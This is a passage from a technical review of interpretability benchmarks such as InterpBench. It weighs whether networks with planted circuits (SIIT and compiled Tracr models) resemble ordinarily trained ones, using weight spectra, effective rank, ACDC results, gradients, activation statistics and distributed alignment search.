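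Sparse weights can come from training as well as from a compiler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The circuits they found were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Sparsity therefore matters for a benchmark because it can make circuits much simpler, but it is poor evidence of whether a network's weights were trained or compiled.

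Rank is harder to disguise. It is the number of nonzero singular values, but almost every random or trained matrix has full rank because of small, noisy values, so researchers use a softer count called effective rank. One version is the participation ratio, which Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, define as

$$r_2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k s_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k s_k^4},$$

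where $s_k$ are the singular values. If there are ten equal singular values and the rest are zero, $r_2$ is 10. If one value is much larger than all the others, $r_2$ is close to 1. It is 1 for $A$ and 2 for $B$.

For a random $n \times m$ matrix, $r_2$ is about $nm/(n+m)$, which is 32 for a 64 × 64 matrix. The compiled head in `frac_prevs` has an $r_2$ of 1. Pretrained language models seem to fall between these two cases. Shihab and colleagues measured the matrices that determine where heads attend, in selected layers of four models with billions of weights. In Llama-3.1-8B the median $r_2$ was 6.2 out of a maximum of 128, while random matrices of the same shape would give about 120. They chose the layers partly because their spectra were concentrated, so a typical layer probably has a higher value.

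Training does not reduce the rank of every weight matrix. *Dynamic Rank Adjustment for Accurate and Efficient Neural Network Training* (2025) reports a noticeable fall in only three layers of ResNet20, an image network. The timing of the fall can also vary. In a phenomenon called grokking, some networks memorise their training data first and learn the general rule only much later. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that this late improvement coincides with a shift to low-rank weights.

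InterpBench trains its networks until nearly every intervention gives the right result. An ordinary network may reach perfect accuracy much earlier. If we stopped its training at that point, a difference in rank between the two networks might reflect the length of training rather than the planted circuit.

Many InterpBench networks are also too small for this test. When each head has only one dimension, the matrix describing what it moves has rank at most one, however the network is trained. Rank could distinguish planted heads from ordinary ones only in the larger models, such as the longer version of `frac_prevs`, which has a width of 120.

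### Singular-value spectra and the dispute over heavy tails

The full list of singular values, called the spectrum, contains more information than any single measure of rank. The spectrum of a random matrix is a good baseline for comparison. If the entries of a large $n \times m$ matrix are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, nearly all its singular values lie between $\sigma\,|\sqrt n - \sqrt m|$ and $\sigma(\sqrt n + \sqrt m)$, and their distribution follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. Singular values outside this range suggest that training has added structure to the matrix.

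In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units to classify images. After training, most of the singular values still followed a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur curve. A few were larger than any in a comparable random matrix, and only the directions belonging to large singular values looked clearly non-random.

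Pretrained transformers show a similar pattern, but it varies between matrices. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, the query matrices departed strongly from the random law, while the matrices that produce the attention output stayed close to it. In Pythia, a late block had many more large singular values than an early one. Some matrices also had unusually small singular values, which a measure like $r_2$ would hardly register, but removing them made the models worse at predicting text.

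A network can have learned something even if its weights agree with the random law. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to copy another network whose weights are random, in which case even a perfect copy would look random.

Researchers disagree more about the shape of the upper tail. Martin and Mahoney argued in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that well-trained matrices have heavy-tailed spectra, in which very large values are much more common than the Marchenko–Pastur law allows. They fitted the eigenvalues $\lambda = s^2$ of $W^\top W$ with a power law,

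$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) extends this to nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 pretrained architectures. The fitted $\alpha$ was between 2 and 4 for 70–80% of them, and lower values went with better generalisation.

Thamm and colleagues dispute the power law. If the tail followed one, estimates of $\alpha$ would stay roughly constant over a range of cutoffs for where the tail begins. For most of the networks they examined, the estimates kept changing with the cutoff, and statistical tests of the fits also counted against a power law. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) cites earlier work showing that no test can reliably tell a power law from a log-normal distribution without an exceptionally large sample. In its own experiments, only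 some of the query, key and value matrices had significantly heavier tails than an exponential distribution, a weaker condition than following a power law. According to *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), power laws with an exponential cutoff can describe weight spectra more informatively than pure ones.

More recent work supports the usefulness of heavy tails but doesn't settle this dispute. Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, derive a random-looking bulk with a power-law tail from a mathematical model of gradient descent and report good agreement with small experiments. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, acknowledge that the earlier quality measures lacked a rigorous statistical justification and try to supply one. They derive a score, computed from only the last layer's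 weights, that predicts test accuracy for image models and for the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. Their theory implies an optimal amount of heaviness, so a heavier tail is not always better.

An exponent can be useful even if the power law is wrong. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, use it as a fingerprint for tracing which base model a language model came from, in a collection of up to 499 models. With the $n$ eigenvalues in ascending order, they calculate

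$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k})}, \qquad k = \frac n2.$$

This formula returns a number for any spectrum, even one whose tail doesn't follow a power law. Llama-3.1 and Tulu-3, which was made by training Llama-3.1 further, both have an exponent of about 2.85. Llama-2 has a clearly different spectrum.

The formula would work badly on planted circuits because their matrices are small. *MIB* (2025), a later interpretability benchmark, includes an InterpBench-style model of indirect object identification whose heads have 16 dimensions. A head's query matrix therefore has 16 singular values, and the formula would use the top eight. If the true exponent were 2.85, the standard error would be roughly $1.85/\sqrt8 \approx 0.65$, compared with 0.04 for a matrix with 4,096 singular values. These estimates treat the eigenvalues as independent, which they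 are not. Comparing the singular values directly would be more informative than fitting a tail to them.

*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) explains that a heavy-tailed spectrum can come either from correlations between weights or from a heavy-tailed distribution of individual weights. Shuffling the weights is a useful control because it destroys the correlations but keeps the individual values. If the tail disappears, it came from the arrangement of the weights, which the InterpBench histogram does not show.

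The spectrum also doesn't show which directions the matrix stretches. Shihab and colleagues deleted the top 1% of singular directions in selected layers of four language models and tested the models on five reasoning benchmarks. As a control, they made edits with a matched spectrum but random directions. Deleting the learned directions did more damage than the average control in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, though two of the differences were inconclusive. Two networks with identical spectra could therefore depend on very different information.

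### How layers connect, and how large their weights are

To compare directions, we need to look at more than one matrix at a time. When one layer feeds directly into the next, we can check whether the output directions the first stretches most match the input directions the second stretches most. If unit vectors $u$ and $v$ represent one direction from each layer, their alignment is $|u^\top v|$, which is 1 for a perfect match and typically around $1/\sqrt d$ for random directions in $d$ dimensions. Yunis found that this alignment begins early in training.

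A transformer has no single next layer, since every component can read what any earlier one wrote to the residual stream. But we can do the same for any pair of components. If the earlier one writes with the matrix $W_O$ and the later one reads with $W_I$, the product $W_I W_O$ describes the connection between them. Tan and colleagues point out that this description is exact for InterpBench models, which have no layer normalisation. Dividing the size of the product by the sizes of its factors gives a score between 0 and 1,

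$$c = \frac{\lVert W_I W_O \rVert_F}{\lVert W_I \rVert_F\, \lVert W_O \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Random matrices score about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.125 in a stream of width 64. In a compiled model, the score is 0 unless the later component reads a dimension that the earlier one writes to. In `frac_prevs`, for example, the first MLP block writes `is_x` and the working head takes its values from `is_x`, so the connection between them scores 1. The head's queries and keys depend only on positions, so their connections to the same MLP block score 0.

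This score could reveal a side effect of SIIT that the histogram cannot. The strictness loss penalises variation in an unaligned component's output only if it changes the answer, so training can lower the loss by pointing that output in directions that have little effect on later components. The network's weights would then have ordinary sizes, but the connections out of its unaligned components would have unusually low scores. This is only a prediction, and training could instead shrink those components' output weights.

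Comparing norms layer by layer would detect the second possibility. At initialisation, the Frobenius norm of a matrix depends only on its shape and the chosen scale. In compiled models, norms vary widely between layers, because idle layers have zero weights and attention scores are multiplied by 100. Norms vary less in trained networks, but they still differ between layers, as the large singular values in Pythia's later blocks suggest.

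Comparing norms takes some care because different weights can produce the same behaviour. If we multiply a head's value weights and biases by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, the head's output stays the same, but both norms and both histograms change. Zhang and colleagues found that norm-based measures became less reliable under changes like this, while their own exponent stayed the same. For heads, we can avoid the problem by comparing the product of the value and output matrices, which this rescaling doesn't change.

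Norms are also harder to compare with those of pretrained language models such as Llama. These models use layer normalisation, so the overall size of earlier components' outputs matters much less than it does in an InterpBench model. A small, ordinarily trained network without layer normalisation is a fair comparison.

### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody seems to have published the effective rank, singular-value spectrum, alignment between layers or per-layer norms of SIIT models. The histogram covers sparsity, but only for one matrix. The claim that SIIT produces natural weights therefore rests on this histogram, which mainly rules out a matrix full of zeros.

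Most of the missing evidence would be easy to collect, because the InterpBench weights are public. For each of the larger models, researchers could train 19 ordinary networks on the same task from different starting points, using the same architecture, optimiser and number of updates, then calculate every statistic for all 20 networks and note where the SIIT model ranks. If SIIT produces weights statistically like those of ordinary networks, the SIIT model should be equally likely to rank anywhere from first to twentieth on any one statistic. If SIIT models tended to rank towards one end across many tasks, that would show that SIIT changes the weights, and in what way. Compiled models, rotated compiled models and shuffled networks should rank at the extremes on at least some of the statistics. If they did not, the test would be too weak to rely on.

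The analysis should also measure how much the heads within a layer differ. An ordinary network can share a task among its four heads, while SIIT may require one head to perform the whole task and the other three to have no effect. Averages over a layer could hide this difference, and a circuit discovery method could exploit it.

Comparing SIIT models with pretrained language models also requires correcting for matrix size, since even random matrices of such different sizes have different spectra. Researchers could divide each singular value by the largest one expected for a random matrix of the same shape and scale, then check for patterns such as the contrast between query and attention-output matrices. They would need to include the ordinary toy networks as well. If those differ from Pythia as much as the SIIT models do, the cause is probably the networks' size or their simple tasks, and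 a better way of planting circuits would not remove the difference.

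## Comparing activations, gradients and responses to interventions

Researchers can also judge realism by running the same analysis tool on a network with a planted circuit and on an ordinary one, then comparing the results. This fits the purpose of a benchmark better than comparing weights does, because people use networks with planted circuits to predict how a tool will perform on ordinary ones.

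### ACDC on compiled, planted and ordinary networks

Gupta and colleagues did this with ACDC, whose threshold controls how many edges it deletes. For each task, they took a compiled model, an SIIT model and an ordinarily trained model, all with the same architecture, and followed the same steps:

1. Run ACDC at one threshold and note which components it rejects.
2. Mean-ablate all the rejected components together and measure the network's accuracy.
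3. Repeat this at other thresholds to get a curve of accuracy against threshold.
4. Correlate the curves of two networks.

On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the ordinary network's curve consistently correlated better with the SIIT model's curve than with the compiled model's. The table gives average correlations over five tasks and also includes IIT models.

| | Ordinarily trained | Compiled | SIIT |
|---|---|---|---|
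| Compiled | 0.57 | | |
| SIIT | 0.80 | 0.64 | |
| IIT | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

IIT models come closest to the ordinary ones, probably because IIT does not restrict their unaligned components. But Gupta and colleagues are as cautious about the gap between IIT and SIIT here as they are with the weight histograms. Their caution is justified, because the table also shows that SIIT models correlate no better with IIT models, which learned the same program, than with ordinary ones. Gaps of a few hundredths may therefore just reflect variation between trained networks.

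Like the histograms, this test lacks a baseline from pairs of ordinary networks. If such pairs correlate at 0.98, SIIT models are clearly different from ordinary ones, but at about 0.8 the test couldn't distinguish them. It's also unclear what correlation to expect from dissimilar networks. Accuracy generally falls as ACDC removes more of a network, so even very different networks will have somewhat similar curves, which may be why compiled models still reach 0.57.

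A correlation is also unaffected by the height of the curves. For example, accuracies of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 correlate perfectly with 0.6, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.15. Gupta and colleagues partly deal with this by averaging each network's accuracy over the thresholds on all 16 main tasks. By this measure too, the SIIT models were the most similar to the ordinary ones. Neither measure shows whether ACDC keeps the same components in both networks.

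Low output confidence, more than structure, may explain some of the compiled models' poor results. On classification tasks, ACDC applies its threshold to the KL divergence between output probabilities, which depends on how confident the network is. Training tends to make a network confident, while Tracr only ensures that the right label gets the highest score. Suppose a compiled model gives the right label a logit of 1 and three others a logit of 0. The right label then has a probability of 0.48, and a corruption that makes the model choose a wrong label with the same confidence produces a divergence of 0.30. In a trained network that gives the right label a probability of 0.999, the same mistake produces a divergence of about 8. At a threshold of 1, ACDC would delete the edge whose corruption causes the mistake from the compiled model but keep it in the trained one, even if both ran the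 same algorithm. Rescaling the compiled model's logits before running ACDC would show how much this matters.

As in the weight comparison, these SIIT models lack the extra heads of the released ones, so the only components outside the circuit are those the compiler left idle. The strictness loss therefore acted on fewer components, and any harm it does to realism could be greater in the released models.

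Gupta and colleagues also compared how well ACDC finds the known circuit in compiled and SIIT models. Its AUROC for edges was at least as high on the compiled model for all but five tasks, and the same was true of its AUROC for components on almost all tasks. One likely reason is that idle parts of a compiled model write exactly zero, so deleting them changes nothing, while components outside the circuit in an SIIT model still have small effects. (Conmy and colleagues had more trouble with compiled models when they used interchange interventions, but they tested only two.) The comparison by Gupta and colleagues suggests that SIIT models are a harder test than compiled ones, but it does not show that they are as hard as ordinary networks, where ACDC can't be scored this way because the correct circuit isn't known.

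### Small gradients

Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models, which may be why some gradient-based methods rank edges poorly on them. They suggest that the gradients could be small because the models were trained up to 100% IIA and SIIA.

High confidence would make the gradients small. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the right label's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of that label. This is −0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, but only −0.0001 when $p$ is 0.9999. Gradients further back in the network are computed from those at the output, so they shrink too. An ordinary network trained to the same loss should behave similarly, but Gupta and colleagues do not report its gradients. A pretrained language model usually has larger gradients, because the next word is rarely so predictable.

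However, confidence cannot explain small gradients on the tasks with numerical answers. Gupta and colleagues used the mean absolute error for EAP on those tasks, and the slope of an absolute error is 1 or −1 no matter how small the error is.

Interchange interventions might also flatten the network's response around the values that a component normally takes. Suppose a component writes $h = 0$ or $h = 1$, and the network gives the answer "yes" a probability of

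$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(h - 0.5)}}.$$

Changing $h$ from 0 to 1 raises the probability from almost 0 to almost 1, but the slope at $h = 0$ is only 0.0009. A gradient measured at the component's usual value therefore barely reflects its large effect. EAP-IG would still detect the change because it also measures gradients between the two values.

SIIT may leave other traces that a program can learn to recognise. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network to identify circuit edges from gradients and from activations on clean and corrupted prompts. A version that scored each edge without exchanging information between edges reached a median AUROC of 0.926 on 16 held-out SIIT models.

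This version could be relying on a side effect of SIIT. For example, the strictness loss encourages components outside the circuit to stay nearly constant on the task's inputs, so their activations might barely differ between the clean and corrupted prompts. But this version could also have learned something like EAP's rule of multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, which is reasonable evidence in any network. Testing it on IIT models, whose outside components are free to vary, would help to separate these explanations. Either way, the traces do not fully reveal the circuit. When Tan and colleagues limited this version to no more edges than the true circuit contains, its median precision was only 0.381.

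### How much single components matter in GPT-2 small

Single components matter far less in GPT-2 small than in SIIT models, where node effects are often 1.00 inside the circuit and 0.00 outside it. Gupta and colleagues measured node effects in GPT-2 small on 10,000 indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, using the circuit found by hand as the label. The table compares the results with those for the SIIT model of the same task.

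| Network and components | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIIT, inside the circuit | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SIIT, outside | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 small, inside the circuit | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| GPT-2 small, outside | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The mean effect in GPT-2 small is 0.028 for components inside the circuit and 0.009 for those outside it, but about a quarter of the circuit's components have no more effect than a typical component outside it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the real circuit may be more spread out or more redundant.

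The effects of components outside the circuit may be smaller than they look. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in about 0.7% of IOI sentences without intervention. If Gupta and colleagues counted errors in a similar way to Wang and colleagues, a component that does nothing would therefore show an effect of about 0.007, which is very close to the quartiles for components outside the circuit. Subtracting 0.007 leaves means of 0.021 inside the circuit and 0.002 outside it. This separates the two groups more clearly, although single components still matter far less than in the SIIT model.

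These figures leave out the MLP block in the first layer, which has an effect of 0.999. Wang and colleagues did not study this block, and the circuit used as the label does not include it. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends partly on how a circuit is defined. GPT-2 small may need this block to process almost any text, in which case its high effect is not specific to IOI. This question hardly arises for an InterpBench model, which has only one task.

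### Whether strictness makes networks less realistic

*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the behaviour loss and the strictness loss as opposing each other. The behaviour loss encourages the network to use all its components to get the right answer, while the strictness loss discourages it from using most of them. Ordinary training has only the first kind of pressure. IIT training also lacks the strictness loss, and components outside the circuit often have large effects in IIT models. Ordinary networks probably spread their computation across components in a similar way, but Gupta and colleagues did not publish node effects for them.

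The strictness loss is responsible for only part of the contrast with GPT-2 small, because the high effects inside the circuit come from IIT. Suppose two heads each carry a copy of a variable, and later components can use either copy. Swapping one head would then leave the network's answer unchanged, and the IIT loss would penalise the network whenever, according to the program, the answer should change. IIT therefore discourages redundancy inside the circuit, as the strictness loss does outside it.

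GPT-2 small has plenty of redundancy. Anders and Garriga-Alonso point to heads that do the same job in different layers, and to the backup behaviour that their revision of SIIT is meant to prevent. Preventing backup behaviour makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes one of the main reasons circuits in language models are hard to find.

This is worth accepting because, if a component outside the planted circuit contributed a little to the answer, a method that returned it would be partly right, and an answer key that marks each component as in or out could not record that.

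Researchers could instead make redundancy part of the program, for example by having it compute a variable three times and take the majority value. Swapping one copy would never change the answer, but swapping two could. Each of the three components would therefore have a node effect of zero, though the answer key would still be exact. The current training procedure could not plant this circuit reliably, because swapping either a single copy or a component outside the circuit should leave the answer unchanged. Training would have to swap several aligned components at once to distinguish the copies from outside components.

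So far, there is little sign that strictness makes small networks less like ordinary ones. The SIIT models have a slightly lower ACDC correlation than the IIT models and a slightly larger difference in their weight histograms. Both results suggest that strictness has some effect of this kind, but they come from five tasks and one matrix. Node effects differ much more between SIIT models and GPT-2 small, but strictness may not be the main cause, since the networks also differ in size, training data and number of tasks. Measuring node effects in ordinary toy networks would help separate these causes.

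### Norms, sparsity, effective dimension and outliers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which builds a new benchmark on InterpBench, describes the activations of SIIT models as close to those of naturally trained transformers. Gupta and colleagues make the same claim, but their evidence is the weight histogram and the ACDC test, neither of which compares activations directly. Four statistics would be worth comparing:

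- **Norm.** The length $\lVert h \rVert_2$ of the residual stream vector $h$ at one position, and how it changes from layer to layer.
- **Sparsity.** The share of coordinates that are zero or close to it.
- **Effective dimension.** The number of principal components needed to explain, say, 90% of the variance. An alternative is the participation ratio, with the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix in place of a weight matrix's squared singular values.
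- **Outlier dimensions.** Coordinates far larger than the rest, measured for example by dividing the largest absolute value by the median one.

Sparsity and outliers depend on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the residual stream changes them. Norm and effective dimension stay the same.

The published measurements for InterpBench cover little more than the norms of a few components outside the circuit. These components include the last-layer head in `frac_prevs` and, in a model that counts words by length, the last MLP, which has a norm of 1.33 ± 0.55. Gupta and colleagues also translated each component's output into scores for the possible answers and found that many components correlated with the network's output. This correlation is weak evidence of how much a component contributes, because even a tiny signal can correlate strongly.

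Pretrained language models often have extreme outliers called massive activations. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) defines them as 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than typical values in the same layer, and tracks them during the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they usually occur at a single token position, hardly change from input to input, and act as a built-in bias on attention. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes a major explanation for them, which is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1 even if there is nothing useful to attend to, a problem that Tracr solves with its start token.

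One such outlier can dominate the effective dimension. Suppose that 999 coordinates each have a variance of 1, and one more coordinate has a value of 1,000 at one position in every 100 and zero elsewhere. That coordinate has a variance of 9,900, which is 91% of the total, so the participation ratio is about 1.2. Excluding the outlier positions raises it to 999.

Pretrained models show a similar contrast. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that the largest activations were around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. In models with large middle-layer activations, one or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while models whose activations grew gradually needed hundreds. The low figure for Llama may depend on which token positions the measurement included, since other researchers have found that the first token in Llama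 models can have a very large norm.

Outliers depend partly on the training method, so they are not a simple test of realism. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters in which replacing Adam with another optimiser prevented the usual outliers. Changing the architecture may be less effective. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave language models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the outliers reappeared inside it.

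An InterpBench network with a residual stream four dimensions wide can't have an effective dimension in the hundreds, so the only useful comparison for networks this small is an ordinary network of the same size. If both lack outliers, the cause is more likely to be their size, task or architecture than the planted circuit.

### Real and synthetic activations

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations directly, without a network, to test sparse autoencoders, which try to split activations into separate features. It puts 16,384 known features into 768 dimensions and makes some features depend on others. The activation norms have a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5, chosen to match layer 10 of Pythia-160m.

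Chanin and Garriga-Alonso judged realism by how the tools behaved, as in the ACDC test. Several patterns known from language models reappeared. For instance, the autoencoders that reconstructed the activations best were poor at recovering the features, and simple supervised classifiers detected features better than any autoencoder, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974 compared with about 0.88. This supports using the synthetic data to compare autoencoders, but it only checks patterns people already knew about. The researchers acknowledge that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They also say they do not know how many features or how much superposition would be realistic.

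Matching more statistics may not be enough either. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, made synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and therefore the same effective dimension. They fed both kinds into later layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured how much the norm changed. Real activations usually grew moderately, while synthetic ones often shrank. At the best layer of each model, the change in norm alone separated real from synthetic activations with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997.

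They also moved step by step from one activation to another and measured how quickly the output changed. Pairs of real activations usually had a barrier between them, a region where small steps caused unusually large changes in the output. Synthetic pairs generally had no such barrier. Barrier height separated real from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996.

SIIT models could therefore match ordinary networks on all four statistics and still process their activations differently. Norm growth would be a poor way to compare them with Llama, because InterpBench models have no layer normalisation. However, researchers could look for barriers in both SIIT models and ordinary toy networks. The results might also change how we interpret the small gradients. In the example with $p(h)$, the response is flat near the values that occur and steep between them, much like the regions that Finlayson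 and colleagues found around real activations. If the response has the same shape in ordinary toy networks, this flatness is not peculiar to SIIT.

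## Circuits tied to whole components and representations spread across them

InterpBench's alignment maps assign each variable of the program to a whole attention head, MLP block or layer. A swap replaces everything a component writes, so this assumes that the component encodes only that variable.

In pretrained networks, components and functions match less neatly. Several heads in GPT-2 small do the same job in the indirect object identification circuit, so later heads read a sum of their outputs, which no single head controls. One component can also serve many tasks, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. Anders and Garriga-Alonso mention the classic example of a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

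A small example shows why this is a problem for swaps. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and two neurons together store the sum $S = a + b$ and the third number $c$:

$$n_1 = \tfrac{S}{2} + c, \qquad n_2 = \tfrac{S}{2} - c.$$

Later layers recover $S$ as $n_1 + n_2$ and $c$ as $(n_1 - n_2)/2$. With (1, 3, 2) as the base and (4, 4, 1) as the source, replacing only the base's $S$ with the source's should make the network answer 8 + 2 = 10.

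| Taken from the source | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $S$ | $c$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| $n_1$ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| $n_2$ | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Both neurons | 5 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Only their sum | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Swapping either neuron alone gives a wrong value of $S$, and swapping both gives the right value but also transfers $c$. The network runs the intended program exactly, but no assignment of whole neurons to variables describes it. Both neurons are polysemantic, even though two variables fit into two dimensions without superposition.

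### Several circuits through one MLP block

One remedy keeps whole components as the unit but makes several circuits share them. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained transformers in which more than one circuit runs through the same MLP block, hoping that its neurons would become polysemantic. They used four tasks, each with an answer at every token:

- **Parentheses balancer.** Decide whether the brackets so far are balanced. The program counts +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, then checks that the running total is now zero and has never been negative.
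- **Left greater.** Decide whether there are more opening than closing brackets.
- **Duplicate remover.** Blank out any token that repeats the one just before it.
- **Unique extractor.** Blank out any token that has appeared before.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso wrote a program for each task by hand and trained each one separately into a transformer, to check that heads and MLP blocks could carry it out. The bracket-balance checker needed a special dataset because random strings of brackets are almost never balanced, so a network could score about 99% by always answering "no". They mixed balanced strings with strings that fail only one of the two checks, which also makes a swap more likely to change the correct answer.

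They then combined the programs. A token at the start of each input specifies the task, and a spare attention head reads it. The tasks' circuits share MLP blocks but not attention heads. The combined program runs every task's program on every input, then outputs the answer for the specified task. All the programs run each time, so swapping a shared block replaces the variables of every task that uses it.

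Swaps between tasks are awkward because the source may contain tokens that the base task's program doesn't recognise. The combined program replaces these with random tokens that it does recognise. The network isn't given the replacements, so some of its training labels are probably partly noise.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso used their revised version of SIIT to train combined models, which they released. They did not get the chance to test whether any neurons had become polysemantic, and they call the models only "hopefully polysemantic".

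There are reasons to doubt that the tasks' variables are in superposition. The IIT loss depends on the whole block's output, so it is the same whether the tasks share neurons or use separate ones. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared when features were rarely active together. But here a swap can require any task's variables, so the block may have to compute all of them on every input. Anders and Garriga-Alonso say that superposition would require either many more tasks or a narrower residual stream.

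Researchers could check this fairly easily with the released models by swapping one neuron at a time and counting the tasks on which the swap changes the answer. They would need to compare unrelated tasks, because a neuron that matters for both bracket tasks may just be storing the running total.

### Distributed alignment search

Another remedy is to align variables with directions instead of components. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such directions in a trained network. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and rotates back. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, $R$ is the rotation, and $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the new activations are

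$$h' = R^{\top}\bigl(P R\, h_s + (I - P) R\, h_b\bigr).$$

When $k = 1$, this simplifies to

$$h' = h_b + u\,u^{\top}(h_s - h_b),$$

where $u$ is the unit vector along the chosen direction. In the two-neuron example, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $h_s - h_b = (1, 3)$. The swap adds (2, 2) to (4, 0), which gives the (6, 2) in the last row of the table.

Geiger and colleagues find $R$ by gradient descent. They freeze the network and the program, swap activations along the current directions, and adjust $R$ to bring the network's answer closer to the program's. DAS uses the same loss as IIT but trains the map instead of the weights. Researchers have to choose $k$ themselves, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version, Boundless DAS, that learns it.

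Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. The program has two intermediate variables, one for each pair's comparison. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found directions with an IIA of 100%. A search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60%, and the whole-neuron alignment closest to the one DAS found reached 73%. Chance is about 50%, and these figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training data. When they tried to split the direction for the first comparison into parts that identified the objects, IIA fell to chance, so the network seems to store the result of the comparison rather than the objects.

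As a control, they ran DAS on untrained networks. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They interpret this as evidence that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. But the result also shows that IIA can rise in a network that has learned nothing, if there are enough dimensions to search.

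### Training a circuit into chosen directions

The same rotation could be used to plant a circuit:

1. Choose a random rotation $R$ before training and assign some of the rotated coordinates to each variable.
2. Swap a variable's coordinates between two inputs and train the weights until the network gives the program's answer.
3. Swap coordinates that belong to no variable and penalise any change in the answer, as the strictness loss does for components.

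*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as setting aside part of the activations for activity that does not affect behaviour. The coordinates in step 3 resemble this leftover subspace.

Gupta and colleagues list training on subspaces as future work for InterpBench. Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered assigning variables to subspaces that overlap on a few neurons, which would have forced those neurons to be polysemantic. They decided against it because they wanted polysemanticity to arise naturally. Tracr-Injection, a related approach, puts a program's variables into a subspace of a pretrained language model's residual stream.

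Planting a variable in a rotated direction of the residual stream adds little if the transformer has no layer normalisation, because researchers can rotate the stream after training without changing the model's behaviour, as they can with compiled models. But rotating the hidden neurons of an MLP block after training would change what the block computes, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Training therefore has to find weights that spread the variable across neurons.

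If training specifies only a direction in the residual stream, gradient descent can divide the work of producing it among any number of earlier heads and MLP blocks, in any way that gives the right answers. This is closer to what happens in a pretrained network, but the answer key would then be a direction, not a list of components. Researchers could no longer use it to score ACDC unless they also trained with component-level swaps.

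### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS uses rotations because many researchers think networks store variables in linear directions. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say they know of no variable that a pretrained language model stores non-linearly, although researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks. If pretrained models also have them, finding them will require more flexible maps than rotations.

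However, a map can be too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some setting of each layer's activations.
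- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

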